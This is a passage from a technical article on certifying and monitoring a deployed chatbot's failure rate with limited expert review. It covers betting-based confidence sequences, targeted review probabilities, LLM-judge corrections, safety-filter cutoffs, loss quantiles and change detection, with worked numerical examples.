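where q is the smallest review probability. Under the least-variance rule, this ceiling is 0.012 in the running example. Their formula for the best bet gives 0.047, four times as much, so the condition fails and the result doesn't apply. Under uniform review the condition holds, with a best bet of 0.013 and a ceiling of 0.025.

The condition is easier to meet when the true failure rate is close to the limit, because the best bet is then small anyway. If the operator wanted to certify a rate below 2.3% instead of 3%, the condition would hold under the least-variance rule too. The certificate would take about 8,900 labels instead of the 24,400 needed with uniform review, so the operator would get most of the theoretical saving. At 500 labels a week, it would still take more than four months.

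A larger review budget also helps. Xu and colleagues tested their rule with a budget of 30%, where the weights are much smaller than at 5%. Their targeted plans reached a given precision with fewer labels than random review, both in a simulation and on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They also proved that a slightly wrong rule causes only a limited loss of growth, which depends on the average error in the review probabilities, the squared error of the judge and the bettor's mistakes.

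### From uncertainty scores to probabilities

An operator has to estimate s before seeing the label. For numerical labels, Zrnic and Candès suggest training a second model on past cases to predict the size of the first model's error. For yes-or-no labels, they suggest the score 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the model's stated probability of a "yes". The score is 1 when p is 0.5 and close to 0 when p is near 0 or 1.

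In the running example, this score is 0.002 for easy conversations and 0.4 for hard ones. Making the review probability proportional to it would mean reviewing 0.24% of easy conversations and 48% of hard ones. The variance would be 0.413, and the certificate would take about 9,100 labels. This variance is worse than under uniform review, even though the probabilities behind the score are accurate, because the score is proportional to the failure rate rather than its square root. That difference matters a great deal for rare outcomes but little for common ones.

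Zrnic and Candès avoid such extremes by averaging the score-based probability with the uniform one. By default, they weight the two equally when labels arrive one at a time. Equal weights give probabilities of 2.6% for easy conversations and 26.4% for hard ones, with a variance of 0.098, almost the minimum. The certificate then needs about 920 labels, so in this example the average works better than the formula it was meant to approximate.

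Averaging also creates a *probability floor*, a minimum review probability for every conversation. If uniform review has weight τ, the floor is τB, so the review part of the variance is at most 1/τ times its value under uniform review, however wrong the scores are. With equal weights, it is at most twice that value.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture from data. They start from any targeted rule and move along a path toward uniform review, keeping the total number of reviews constant. In their experiments, the best path multiplied powers of the targeted and uniform probabilities instead of averaging them. At its midpoint, the review probability is proportional to the square root of the score, which gives 2.2% and 31% in the running example, close to the least-variance rule. They estimate the judge's errors from an initial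 batch of labels and pick the point on the path with the lowest estimated variance. To allow for bad estimates, they can instead pick the point with the lowest variance when the errors are as unfavorable as a set limit allows.

They tested this on survey answers about a presidential candidate. When the model had little training data, using its uncertainty to choose people gave less precise estimates than choosing them at random, while the robust version did better than both. They also used GPT-4o's stated confidence to decide which texts humans should label for political bias, politeness and misinformation. Language models are often overconfident, so some texts had a tiny chance of being reviewed, and the resulting intervals were often wide. The robust version was essentially never worse than random review.

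Li and colleagues' guarantee that the robust version matches or beats both extremes holds only for large samples and consistent error estimates. It also assumes that the cases keep coming from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover an assistant that starts failing where it used to be reliable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen limit can put the rule too close to uniform review or too far from it.

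### Failures where nobody expects them

Suppose an update makes the assistant quote last year's prices in answer to simple questions. Easy conversations now fail 3% of the time, causing 270 failures a week instead of 9, and the overall failure rate rises to 4.7%. Users believe the prices and don't complain. The judge's estimated failure probability for each easy conversation is still 0.1%.

The standard deviation for easy conversations is now 0.17 instead of 0.032, but the review probabilities still reflect the old value. Under the least-variance rule, the review part of the variance becomes

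0.9 × 0.0291/0.0231 + 0.1 × 0.16/0.292 = 1.19.

Under uniform review it is 0.84. The judge's outdated guesses add another 2 to 3% in both cases. A rule that was 3.6 times better by this measure before the update is now about 40% worse.

| Review plan | Reviews of easy conversations per week | Silent failures found per week | Review part of the variance | Average time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
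| Uniform (5% and 5%) | 450 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 1.4 weeks |
| Uncertainty score alone (0.24% and 48%) | 22 | 0.6 | 11.0 | 13 weeks |
| Half uniform, half score (2.6% and 26%) | 236 | 7.1 | 1.06 | 1.4 weeks |
| Least variance (2.3% and 29%) | 208 | 6.2 | 1.19 | 1.5 weeks |
| Fewest labels for a certificate (about 3.5% and 18.5%) | 315 | 9.5 | 0.83 | 1.2 weeks |

The alarm times assume the best fixed bet for each plan and a judge that never updates its guesses. They differ less than the variances do, except in the second row. In the alarm game, a failure with a large weight helps the operator, so some of the extra variance comes from large wins. The least-variance rule delays the alarm by only about a day. Large weights have no such benefit when estimating the failure rate. After one week, the estimate's standard error would be 1.1 percentage points under the least-variance rule and 0.9 under uniform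 review.

A plan with no floor is also dangerous because it may include too few reviews of easy conversations to show that they have become less predictable. An operator who keeps re-estimating s from new labels can shift reviews back to easy conversations when the estimate for them changes. The least-variance split after the update is 4.4% and 10.3%. But that estimate can change only when experts find failures in easy conversations. With 208 reviews of these conversations, experts would find about six failures in the first week, whereas with 22 they would have roughly an even chance of finding none.

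The plan in the last row needs the fewest labels for a certificate before the update, and afterwards it measures the new failures slightly better than uniform review does. Raising the floor from 2.3% to 3.5% therefore seems an easy choice for this assistant. The best floor would be different with other failure rates, and an operator can find it by repeating these calculations for the changes that would do the most harm.

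### Learning the rule from past labels

In November 2026, Gao and colleagues published Adaptive Human Auditing and Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference (AAELI), a method that learns the review rule and the judge's correction together. One or more language models score every case, and humans audit some of the cases.

Reviewers first label randomly chosen cases until there are 30 labels. The method then fits two models to the labels so far. Both use a case's features and the judges' scores, one to predict the average label and the other to predict the average squared label. Subtracting the square of the first prediction from the second, then taking the square root, gives an estimate of the label's conditional standard deviation. Each label is weighted by the inverse of the probability that its case was chosen for review, so that the kinds of cases reviewed most often don't dominate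 the fit.

The review probability is the estimated s divided by a constant, but never below a fixed floor or above 1. The constant is chosen so that the average probability equals the budget. Calculating it requires no labels, because the estimated s is available for every case, reviewed or not.

AAELI's confidence sequence comes from the usual betting games, one for each candidate value μ of the average label. Apart from a scale factor, the score for one case is

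f − μ + (R/q)(L − f).

This is the corrected loss minus μ, except that the guess f is now a constant plus a multiple of the first model's raw prediction. The constant and the multiplier are estimated from earlier cases. If the raw prediction is always ten points too high or exaggerates every difference, this adjustment removes the error. The method then averages the wealth over many possible bets in both directions.

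Because the corrected loss is unbiased for any guess, the confidence sequence is exactly valid at any sample size, even if all the judges make the same mistakes. This requires that the cases come independently from a population that doesn't change, and that the human labels are correct. The last assumption matters more under targeted review, since experts are probably more likely to mislabel hard cases.

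*Empirical likelihood*, the older method that this one is named after, gives the observed cases unequal weights so that facts known in advance hold exactly in the weighted sample. Here, the computer is known to have chosen the reviewed cases at random with recorded probabilities, so after weighting, their judge scores should match those of all cases on average. Gao and colleagues proved that learning a single combination of these conditions from past data loses no information to first order. Betting on the three conditions separately would lower the logarithm of the wealth by about 1.5 × ln n after n cases, compared with about 0.5 × ln n for the learned combination.

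They also proved that, for candidate values very close to the truth, the evidence grows at a rate that depends only on the variance, and that no valid method can make it grow faster. Likewise, in the running example, the least-variance rule is right for telling 2.09% from values just above it, where the bets are tiny, but not for ruling out 3% as early as possible.

### How much targeting saves

If the floor doesn't come into play, the least-variance rule reduces the variance by

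Var(s)/B

compared with uniform review. In the running example that is 0.244. What counts is how much s *differs* between cases. If every case is equally uncertain, the gain is zero.

The best rule may help only a little when failures are common. Suppose half of all conversations have a 50% chance of failing and the other half have a 20% chance. The standard deviations are then 0.5 and 0.4, and the best rule reduces the review part of the variance by only 1.2%. For the assistant, with failure rates of 0.1% and 20%, it reduces the review part by 72%.

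In the main real-world test of AAELI, Gao and colleagues measured how often a DeepSeek model agreed with human preferences on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Three cheaper language models served as judges. AAELI needed about 870 human labels to get a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide. The best competing method, an anytime-valid version of the robust method by Li and colleagues, needed about 1,100. On two other datasets, about political leaning and misinformation in news, AAELI needed 15% and 17% fewer labels for the same width.

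Only part of this saving comes from choosing cases well. In a simulation by Gao and colleagues, AAELI's statistical method saved more labels than its rule for choosing cases. The learned rule needed 10.4% fewer labels than random review when both used AAELI's statistics. When cases were reviewed at random, AAELI's statistics needed 36% fewer labels than standard prediction-powered betting and 30% fewer than the Bayes-assisted method of Kilian and colleagues.

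Reviewing the cases the judges were most uncertain about was no better than random review, and reviewing those they disagreed on most was clearly worse. These results depend partly on the simulation Gao and colleagues built, in which a single feature determined which fifth of the cases were hardest to predict but had almost no effect on the judges' scores. Real judges may be better at recognizing difficult cases. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that disagreement between judges shows where a human label is most useful.

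Nobody has shown that AAELI works well for rare failures. Its real-world tests had average labels of 0.62, 0.52 and 0.55. With a failure rate of 2.09%, the initial 30 labels would contain no failures 53% of the time. The estimated s would then be zero everywhere, every conversation would get the floor probability, and the experts would review fewer conversations than the budget allows until they found their first failure. The confidence sequence would remain valid, but an operator should probably start with several hundred random labels instead of 30.

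### The case for random review

Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, doubt that targeting helps much. They reran Zrnic and Candès's post-election survey experiment with the original code, varying only the weight of uniform review. Uniform review alone gave slightly narrower intervals than the recommended equal mix of uniform and targeted review. On two more real datasets and a synthetic one, it did about as well as the mix or slightly better.

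The choice of baseline probably explains part of the advantage that targeting showed in the original work. In the sequential experiments of Zrnic and Candès, the uniform baseline used a fixed prediction model, while the targeted method kept improving its model with the new labels. When Sfyraki and Wang let the model improve under both review rules, the advantage of targeting disappeared. The largest reduction in labels that Zrnic and Candès report, more than 80%, is relative to using no predictions.

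Sfyraki and Wang also have a theoretical result, but it covers only rules that set the review probability before seeing the current case. Such a rule can learn from earlier cases, but it can't treat easy and hard conversations differently. The review part of the variance is then the judge's average squared error divided by the review probability, so the best choice is always the highest probability allowed. The review probability in their learning algorithm rises to the budget rate and stays there. This is consistent with the least-variance rule, which lowers the variance only by treating cases differently.

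Their error bound holds at every step up to a horizon fixed in advance, but their experiments use conventional large-sample intervals computed once at the end. Gao and colleagues made an anytime-valid version of the algorithm. In their simulation, it needed 1,121 labels to reach an interval width of 0.1, compared with 880 for uniform review with a standard method and 620 for AAELI. The algorithm probably used labels inefficiently early on because it starts at its lowest review probability and gives the first labels very large weights.

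The two sets of results are compatible because the teams measured different things. Survey approval, politeness scores and wine ratings are uncertain in nearly every case, so s varies little and is hard to predict. In those settings, random review loses almost nothing and avoids the risk of relying on bad scores to choose cases. The simulation by Gao and colleagues has a built-in difference between predictable and unpredictable cases, and AAELI gained about 10% by detecting it.

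A monitored assistant is often a better candidate for targeting than either, because its failures are rare overall but common in a few recognizable kinds of conversation. An operator who has no evidence yet about where failures occur should start with random review. A few weeks of labels are enough to estimate s for each kind and calculate whether a different split would reduce the number of labels needed.

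### Reviewing a fixed pool

When the cases form a finished set, such as a benchmark or last week's 10,000 conversations, the operator can look at the whole pool before choosing and can set the exact number of labels. *Active testing* draws cases from such a pool one at a time, without replacement, and gives more promising cases a higher chance of being chosen.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge to this method. It computes the judge's loss for every case in the pool and averages these losses. For each labelled case, it takes the difference between the judge's loss and this average, then subtracts a multiple of that difference from the true loss. The differences add up to zero over the pool, so the subtraction removes noise and, if the multiple is fixed in advance, leaves the estimate exactly unbiased. Estimating the multiple from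 the same labels adds a small bias that vanishes as labels accumulate.

The best case to review next is one where the loss left after the subtraction is likely to be large. A second model predicts this, and the method mixes in a little uniform sampling so that every case has some chance of being chosen. In tests on tabular data and images, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' method estimated the risk more accurately than earlier active-testing methods.

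The method has two drawbacks for continuous monitoring, though. Its result describes only the pool, not conversations that arrive later. Its confidence intervals are valid only when the sample is large and the number of labels is fixed in advance, so they aren't reliable under repeated checks as labels arrive.

*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) also relies on large-sample intervals, although its method can process cases one at a time as well as in a pool. OPAL learns a smooth curve that turns an uncertainty score into a review probability, choosing the curve with the lowest estimated variance. For rare failures, it could therefore learn something like a square root without being given that shape in advance. When used to estimate from chest X-rays how the odds of an enlarged heart differ between patients above and below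 40, OPAL was as precise as random sampling with nearly three times as many labels. That figure includes the benefit of the model's predictions as well as the choice of cases.

Ma and Candès show that the best cases to review also depend on what the operator wants to estimate. If the operator wants to compare the odds of failure in hard and easy conversations, the estimate for easy ones is the less precise of the two, because it rests on very few failures. By their formula, experts should then review 5.1% of easy conversations and 3.7% of hard ones, whereas for the overall failure rate they should review a larger share of the hard ones.

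In the betting game, an operator can set each arriving case's review probability with OPAL's curve, without using OPAL's intervals, or with any other rule, as long as no probability falls below a floor. Gao and colleagues used the robust rule of Li and colleagues this way, and Zrnic and Candès describe the same step in an appendix. Active testing is harder to adapt to the game because each draw changes the pool of remaining cases.

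## Safe prediction sets, thresholds and loss quantiles with limited review

So far the operator has only measured the assistant. Many deployed systems have a setting that trades usefulness against safety, such as the cutoff of a filter that blocks suspicious answers. A stricter cutoff stops more failures but also blocks more good answers. The operator wants the loosest cutoff that keeps the risk below a limit, and expert labels can help find it.

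### Starting from the safest setting

A *prediction set* is a set of possible answers that a model gives instead of a single answer. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) consider sets with one parameter, β, where raising β can only add answers. They call the result a *risk-controlling prediction set* if a procedure chooses β from labeled data so that the risk is at most θ with probability at least 1 − α. The parameter θ limits how often future sets go wrong, and α limits the chance that an unlucky sample of labels leads to a β whose risk exceeds θ.

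Xu and colleagues use image classification as their main example. The prediction set contains the most probable classes, added one by one until their probabilities sum to at least β. Suppose a classifier gives a scan a 70% chance of showing a benign lump, 20% for a cyst, 8% for a tumor and 2% for an infection. With β at 0.85, the set is "benign lump or cyst". At 0.95 it also includes the tumor, and at 1 it includes everything. The loss is 1 if the true class is missing from the set, but it can also depend on which class is missing. In an example from Bates and colleagues, the loss for leaving out a stroke is 1,000 times the loss for leaving out "normal".

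A filter for chatbot answers has the same structure. A safety classifier gives each answer a suspicion score, and the filter replaces every answer that scores above a cutoff with a standard reply. The loss is 1 if the filter lets a failure through, and 0 otherwise.

Both systems have a setting that is safe without any evidence. A prediction set that contains every class always includes the true one, and a filter that shows nothing can't show a failure. The operator starts at this setting because it is safe, then relaxes it as labels arrive because it is useless. Starting at the loosest setting and tightening it later would expose users to failures until the experts had found enough of them to justify tightening.

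Bates and colleagues choose β once, from a labeled sample of fixed size. They compute an upper confidence bound on the risk for each β, then take the smallest β such that the bound is below the limit at that β and at every larger one. If an operator repeats this every week and relaxes the filter the first time the procedure allows it, the probability of error can exceed its stated level, as it can with confidence intervals recomputed weekly.

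### One betting game for each setting

Xu and colleagues solve this by playing a separate certificate game for every candidate β:

Eₜ(β) = Eₜ₋₁(β) × (1 + λₜ(θ − Lₜ(β))).

Here Lₜ(β) is the loss case t would have with setting β. One label is enough to update every game. Once an expert has judged an answer, the operator knows the loss at every cutoff, because the answer's score determines which cutoffs would have shown it.

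Suppose the assistant has a filter that gives easy conversations the lowest suspicion scores and ranks the hard ones fairly well. Hard conversations fail 4%, 12%, 24% and 40% of the time, from the least suspicious quarter to the most, which averages to the usual 20%. The operator wants failures that reach users to make up less than 1% of all conversations.

| What the filter shows | Answers shown per week | Failures shown per week | Risk | Average number of labels to unlock the setting |
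|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | none |
| Easy conversations | 9,000 | 9 | 0.09% | 430 |
| Also the least suspicious quarter of the hard ones | 9,250 | 19 | 0.19% | 600 |
| Also the second quarter | 9,500 | 49 | 0.49% | 1,850 |
| Also the third quarter | 9,750 | 109 | 1.09% | stays locked with at least 95% probability |
| Everything | 10,000 | 209 | 2.09% | stays locked with at least 95% probability |

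The operator may use a setting once its account and the accounts of all stricter settings have reached 20. The label counts assume random review and the best fixed bet for each setting. At 500 labels a week, the filter could show easy conversations within a week and 95% of all answers after about 3.7 weeks.

The operator needs no correction for the number of settings tested, although picking one after seeing the results usually requires it. Let u be the strictest setting whose risk is above the limit, which in the table is the one that also shows the third quarter. The operator doesn't know which setting is u, but it depends only on the assistant and the filter, not on the labels. The operator can reach an unsafe setting only after the account for u has reached 20. The game in that account is unfavorable, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This bound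 holds at every moment and for every setting the operator might choose, however many are on the list.

Xu and colleagues apply Ville's inequality to the smallest safe β instead, assuming that its risk is exactly θ. That assumption is true when the risk changes continuously with β, but in the table the risk jumps from 1.09% to 0.49%. Using u also works when the risk jumps.

### Reviewing the answers that the filter blocks

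When experts review only some conversations, the operator replaces each loss with its weighted version, or with the corrected loss if a judge is available. In the image example, the classifier can serve as its own judge, estimating the loss as the total probability it assigns to the classes outside the set.

Experts also have to review answers that the filter currently blocks. If they review only answers that users see, the operator can't learn how often the second quarter of hard conversations fail, and so can't tell whether the filter can safely show them. The weighted formula would then count every blocked answer as a success, and the accounts for the looser settings would grow without evidence that those settings are safe.

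This conflicts with the least-variance rule for choosing reviews. Xu and colleagues aim their reviews at the current setting, where a blocked answer always has a loss of 0, so without a minimum review probability the rule would never select blocked answers. A filter needs this minimum, and it should probably be higher for answers just above the cutoff, because the next decision depends on them.

### Cases that break the assumptions

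Xu and colleagues assume that all cases come independently from one distribution. Suppose the operator has shown 95% of answers for a year. Then the update with last year's prices arrives, and easy conversations begin to fail 3% of the time. The filter now lets through 310 failures a week, but the limit is 100. The account for the current setting has grown so large that, at the same bet, it takes about four and a half weeks to fall below 20. The rule tightens the filter only after that, and the next stricter setting still lets through 280 a week. An operator therefore needs a separate alarm for the answers that users see.

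The filter can also break the assumption, because some users who receive the standard reply will rephrase their question and try again. The conversations that arrive under a strict setting may therefore differ from those that arrive under a loose one.

The other assumption is that the risk is *monotone*, meaning that a stricter setting never has a higher risk. A filter's risk is monotone if it counts failures among all conversations, because blocking more answers can't increase the number of failures released. But a contract may instead limit failures among the answers *released*. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a hospital that allows failures in at most 5% of the answers its medical assistant releases. If a filter releases 1,000 of 10,000 answers and 100 of these fail, the risk is 1% over all conversations but 10% among released answers.

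The risk among released answers isn't always monotone in the cutoff, so a stricter cutoff can raise it. Suppose that five of the nine failures in easy conversations are fluent inventions that the safety classifier scores as least suspicious. A cutoff that releases only the 100 least suspicious answers then has a failure rate of 5%, while one that releases all 9,000 easy answers has a rate of 0.1%. An operator who has good evidence for the looser cutoff but tightens it as a precaution makes the failure rate 50 times higher.

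Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, proved that a scan in a fixed order is valid even if the risk rises and falls, as long as it stops at the first setting that fails the test. Their proof is for a sample of fixed size, and they suggest extending the method of Xu and colleagues to such risks. For a finite list of settings, the argument with u already does this, because it relies only on the order of the list and doesn't assume that the risk is monotone. But the scan may not get far. In the last example, it would probably never get past the 100-answer cutoff to the good one behind it.

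Khosravi and Huo avoid getting stuck by giving each cutoff its own share of the allowed error, so the operator can skip a bad cutoff. Their game multiplies the wealth by

1 + λₜAₜ(θ − Lₜ),

where Aₜ is 1 if the cutoff would release the answer and 0 otherwise, so a blocked answer leaves the wealth unchanged. With their 15 cutoffs and a total error of 5%, an account must first reach about 490 instead of 20, which takes roughly twice as many labels. Even so, skipping may be faster than scanning in order, because a very strict cutoff releases few answers and so collects evidence slowly.

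Their guarantee is also somewhat weaker. The observed failure rate among released answers may exceed the limit by a margin that shrinks as the system releases more, and the proof requires the safe cutoffs to stay roughly stable between resets. In their tests on eight specialist benchmarks, their method was the only one of ten that both met its risk criterion and kept releasing answers in every setting. But an automatic check labeled every answer in those tests, so labels were never scarce.

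### What the experiments found

In the tests with a 30% review budget mentioned earlier, Xu and colleagues used a limit of 0.1 and an error of 0.05. They compared four review policies:

- label every case
- label a random 30% of cases
- choose cases by the uncertainty of a pretrained model
- start from that model's estimates and improve them with each new label

In the simulation, each case had a known probability of being positive, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The system flagged every case whose probability was at least β, and flagging a negative case counted as a loss. Each of the 100 trials allowed 2,500 labels. Labeling every case used them up after 2,500 cases, while the other policies could spread them over about 8,300 cases.

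The risk in this simulation is (1 − β)²/2, so the best safe β is 1 − √0.2, or 0.5528. The paper gives 0.5578, apparently by mistake. The risk at that value would be 0.098, so the error hardly affects the comparison of the policies.

The second test used ImageNet, with sets built as in the scan example and 3,000 labels per trial. The best safe β was 0.8349. In both tests, the two targeted policies reached a lower β than the other two at every number of labels, and each policy broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials. A hundred trials would reveal a method that often broke the limit, but they can't distinguish a true error rate of 3% from one of 5%.

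The simulation is especially favorable to targeting because the model's probabilities are exactly right and, near the best β, about 55% of cases fall below the cutoff, where they can't cause a loss. By the formula from the previous section, the least-variance rule then cuts the review part of the variance by 59% compared with random review. The ImageNet test is more realistic because its classifier can be wrong. The pretrained and learned policies did almost equally well there, so learning from the new labels added little to what the classifier provided. Neither test covers rare failures or a budget as small as 5%.

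### Simpler methods with more labels or a fixed sample

Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, replace the betting games with a safety margin. After n labels, the operator uses the loosest setting whose observed average loss is at most θ − γₙ. For losses between 0 and 1 and a limit of at most one half, the margin is

γₙ = 1.44 × √(θ(1 − θ)hₙ/n), with hₙ = 2 ln(1 + log₂(n/m)) + ln(π²/(6α)).

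The number m is the sample size at which the method starts to be useful. An operator can calculate the margin before collecting data, whereas how a betting game progresses depends on the bets and the losses.

This convenience requires more labels. With a 1% limit and a 5% error probability, the margin exceeds the limit until there are 718 labels, so the filter shows no answers before then. In the betting game, 299 labels are enough if none of them is a failure. The setting that shows 95% of answers would pass after about 4,850 labels if the observed failure rate matched the true one. Choosing a larger m in advance could reduce this to about 2,760. The betting game needs 1,850 on average with the best bet, and more if the operator has to learn the bet.

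The margin shrinks in proportion to √(ln ln n/n). Hultberg and colleagues also show that, for the loss that counts missed answers and under mild conditions, any margin of this kind that shrinks faster is certain to let the risk exceed the limit eventually. The standard margin in *conformal prediction*, a common way to build prediction sets, controls the risk only on average over many possible samples. With a limit of 10% and 500 labeled cases, the sets built from a particular sample have a 48% chance of exceeding the limit.

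Their method requires a label for every calibration case. A random sample of conversations works, since the reviewed cases then have the same distribution as the rest. They also give a version for future cases that differ from the calibration data in a known way, which weights each loss by how much more or less common such cases will be in future. That version should also work with a fixed plan of targeted review, because the operator knows how the reviewed cases differ from the rest, but it doesn't cover a plan that changes in response to the labels.

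Einbinder and colleagues use a judge's guesses for many unlabeled cases, but their method requires a fixed sample and its guarantee covers only one decision. The main version combines each labeled case with a block of unlabeled ones to get a corrected loss between −1 and 2, then computes an upper bound on the average corrected loss. For losses of 0 or 1, another version computes separate exact binomial bounds on the judge's average guess and on the rate at which the judge misses a loss, then adds the two bounds.

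They tested both versions on ImageNet with a limit of 15% and an allowed 10% chance of exceeding it. The exact binomial version did best with few labels, and the main version did better once there were a few thousand. A third version, which relied on a large-sample approximation, exceeded the limit in 18% of trials with 130 labels, rather than the allowed 10%.

Their test also shows how a judge can mislead an operator when the same model builds the sets. Einbinder and colleagues filled in each missing label with the classifier's most probable class. The classifier scores this class at least as high as the true one, so any set that contains the true class also contains the guess. Treating the guesses as real labels therefore made the risk look too low, and the resulting sets missed the true class too often.

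### How bad the failures are

In a failure rate, a harmless slip counts as much as a dangerous answer. Suppose the experts instead grade each answer, and the assistant's 209 weekly failures consist of 120 minor ones with a loss of 0.2, 60 moderate ones with 0.5, 24 serious ones with 0.8 and five dangerous ones with 1. The average loss over all answers is 0.78%, which doesn't show whether the assistant makes many small mistakes or a few terrible ones.

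A *quantile* of the loss is more informative. The 99% quantile is the smallest value that at most 1% of losses exceed. The operator can find an upper bound on it with the same procedure as for the filter, using the severity level c as the setting. For each c, the operator bets against the hypothesis that at least 1% of answers have a loss above c. The operator starts at c = 1, which is safe because no loss exceeds 1. Lowering c can only increase the share of losses above it. When the accounts for c and all higher levels have reached 20, the operator can announce that the 99% quantile is at most c.

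| Severity level c | Answers per week with a loss above c | Share | Average number of labels to show that the share is below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.05% | 370 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 0.29% | 850 |
| 0.2 | 89 | 0.89% | about 47,000 |
| 0 | 209 | 2.09% | stays unproven with at least 95% probability |

After less than two weeks of reviews, the operator can typically say that at most 1% of answers are worse than a moderate failure. The true 99% quantile is 0.2, but proving that would take almost two years because 0.89% of answers have a loss above 0.2, which is close to 1%. As with the filter, the chance of ever announcing a bound that is too low is at most 5%, however many levels the operator tests.

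The result depends heavily on the choice of quantile. For the 95% quantile, the operator could show after about 265 labels that more than 95% of answers have no fault, but a manager would learn nothing from this about serious failures. Even the 99% quantile leaves out the five dangerous answers a week. Showing that these make up less than 0.1% of answers would take about 19,500 labels, or 39 weeks. The operator has to choose the quantile before seeing the results, or divide the 5% chance of error among several quantiles.

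*Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing* (Howard and Ramdas, 2019) derives confidence sequences for quantiles in the same way. For continuous data, a value x is the 99% quantile exactly when each new observation has a 99% chance of being at most x. Testing x is therefore the same as testing whether a coin has a 99% chance of landing heads.

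Their simplest formula sets the upper end of the interval at an observed loss slightly above the sample quantile. It works for any distribution and needs no choice of bets, but the interval is wide for extreme quantiles. With a 5% error shared between the two ends, the formula needs about 3,050 labels before its upper bound on the 99% quantile can fall below the maximum loss. In the graded example, the betting game lowers the bound to 0.8 after 370 labels.

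Howard and Ramdas also give a band that covers all quantiles at once, so the operator can choose one after seeing the data. At a 5% error, its half-width after t labels is

0.85 × √((ln ln(et) + 8.12)/t),

where e is about 2.718. After 10,000 labels this is 2.7 percentage points, too wide for the 99% quantile. The half-width falls below one percentage point only after about 77,000 labels. For an operator with 500 reviews a week who cares about rare, severe failures, fixing one quantile in advance is clearly better.

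These formulas require either a label for every observation or a uniform random sample of reviewed cases. With targeted review, the operator can instead use the weighted betting game and count every loss above c as a failure. Waudby-Smith and colleagues provide a weighted band for all quantiles.

If the severity of failures changes over time, there is no single quantile to estimate. *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, October 2026) gives bands for the running average of the loss distributions. The bands hold however each loss depends on earlier ones, and a weighted version sets no upper limit on the weights.

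The width of the band at a given severity level depends on how many new losses have fallen strictly between the nearest earlier losses on either side of that level. Each such loss adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the evidence the band requires. With continuous losses from a fixed distribution, the number of such losses grows with the logarithm of the sample size, so the band still narrows. In the worst case, every new loss falls in the gap and the band never becomes useful. Graded reviews avoid this problem because repeated grades don't count. With five grades, the total addition is at most 3.5, however many answers the experts review.

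## How quickly a rise in failures can be detected

Suppose the assistant has failed 2.09% of the time since launch, and then an update raises the failure rate to 6%. The alarm will be delayed because the operator needs enough labels to show that the extra failures aren't due to chance, and labels come in slowly when experts read only one conversation in 20.

### Restarting the evidence

In an earlier example, a single alarm game with a fixed bet of 1.03 needed 54 weeks at a failure rate of 6% to win back its losses from 40 good weeks. An *e-detector* avoids this by opening a new account with 1 unit of money before every case, so the accounts opened just before the update have lost almost nothing.

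Shin and colleagues define an e-detector as a nonnegative process M that satisfies, as long as nothing has changed,

E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ. For an e-process, the right side would be 1. The total money in all the accounts is an e-detector, because by time τ the operator has put in τ units and none of the games is favorable. If the operator raises an alarm when the total reaches A, the left side is at least A, so E[τ] is too. The average time to a false alarm is therefore at least A cases.

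The operator doesn't have to track each account. Write Gₜ = 1 + λ(Lₜ − θ) for the usual factor in the alarm game. The total money, known as the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, follows

Vₜ = Gₜ × (Vₜ₋₁ + 1),

and the richest account, known as CUSUM, follows

Uₜ = Gₜ × max(Uₜ₋₁, 1).

Both start at 0. The richest account never holds more than the total, so it has the same guarantee. The table shows how the accounts change with the same bet of 1.03.

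| Labels so far | One game from the start | Richest account | All accounts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 good | 0.043 | 0.97 | 30 |
| Then one failure | 0.086 | 2 | 62 |
| Then another failure | 0.17 | 4 | 126 |

When labels are scarce, the total can raise a false alarm without any evidence, because it gains 1 unit on every case that nobody reviews. Cao ran the total and the richest account on 500 streams without any change, at review budgets of 0.2% to 1% and a threshold of 10,000. Within 205,000 cases, the total had raised a false alarm on every stream, and the richest account on at most three. Neither broke its guarantee, which is only that a false alarm takes at least 10,000 cases on average. Shin and colleagues recommend the total because, at the same threshold, it never raises the alarm later than the richest account does. An operator who prefers the total should update it only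 when a label arrives. The figures below use the richest account.

The best bet depends on the new failure rate, which the operator doesn't know. Since an average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, the operator can run one for each of several bets and average them. Cao's census experiments use eight bets.

Detecting a change is harder when the original failure rate is unknown. Shekhar and Ramdas start a new confidence sequence at every case and raise an alarm when no single value lies in all of them. If the failure rate changes by Δ, their bound on the delay applies only when the operator had at least 64 ln(64/(Δ²α))/Δ² labels before the change, where 1/α is the guaranteed average number of labels before a false alarm. For a rise from 2.09% to 6% and an average of 1,000 labels, that is about 735,000 labels, or 28 years at 500 a week. The method may well work with far fewer, but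 the theorem doesn't cover that case. With a known limit, the bound doesn't require any labels from before the change. Saha and Ramdas also study the unknown-rate problem and prove that, under suitable assumptions, no method can have an asymptotically shorter delay than theirs.

### How many labels an alarm takes

At a new failure rate r, the best bet increases the logarithm of the wealth by an average of

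h = r ln(r/θ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − θ))

per label. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily labels distinguish a failure rate of r from one of θ. An alarm takes about (ln A)/h labels. For a 3% limit and a new rate of 6%, h is 0.0121, so with a false-alarm scale A of 1,000 the alarm takes about 6.91/0.01206, or 573 labels.

| New failure rate | h | Labels for an alarm, A = 1,000 | Labels for an alarm, A = 260,000 |
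|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.0016 | 4,430 | 8,000 |
| 6% | 0.0121 | 573 | 1,030 |
| 10% | 0.0530 | 130 | 235 |

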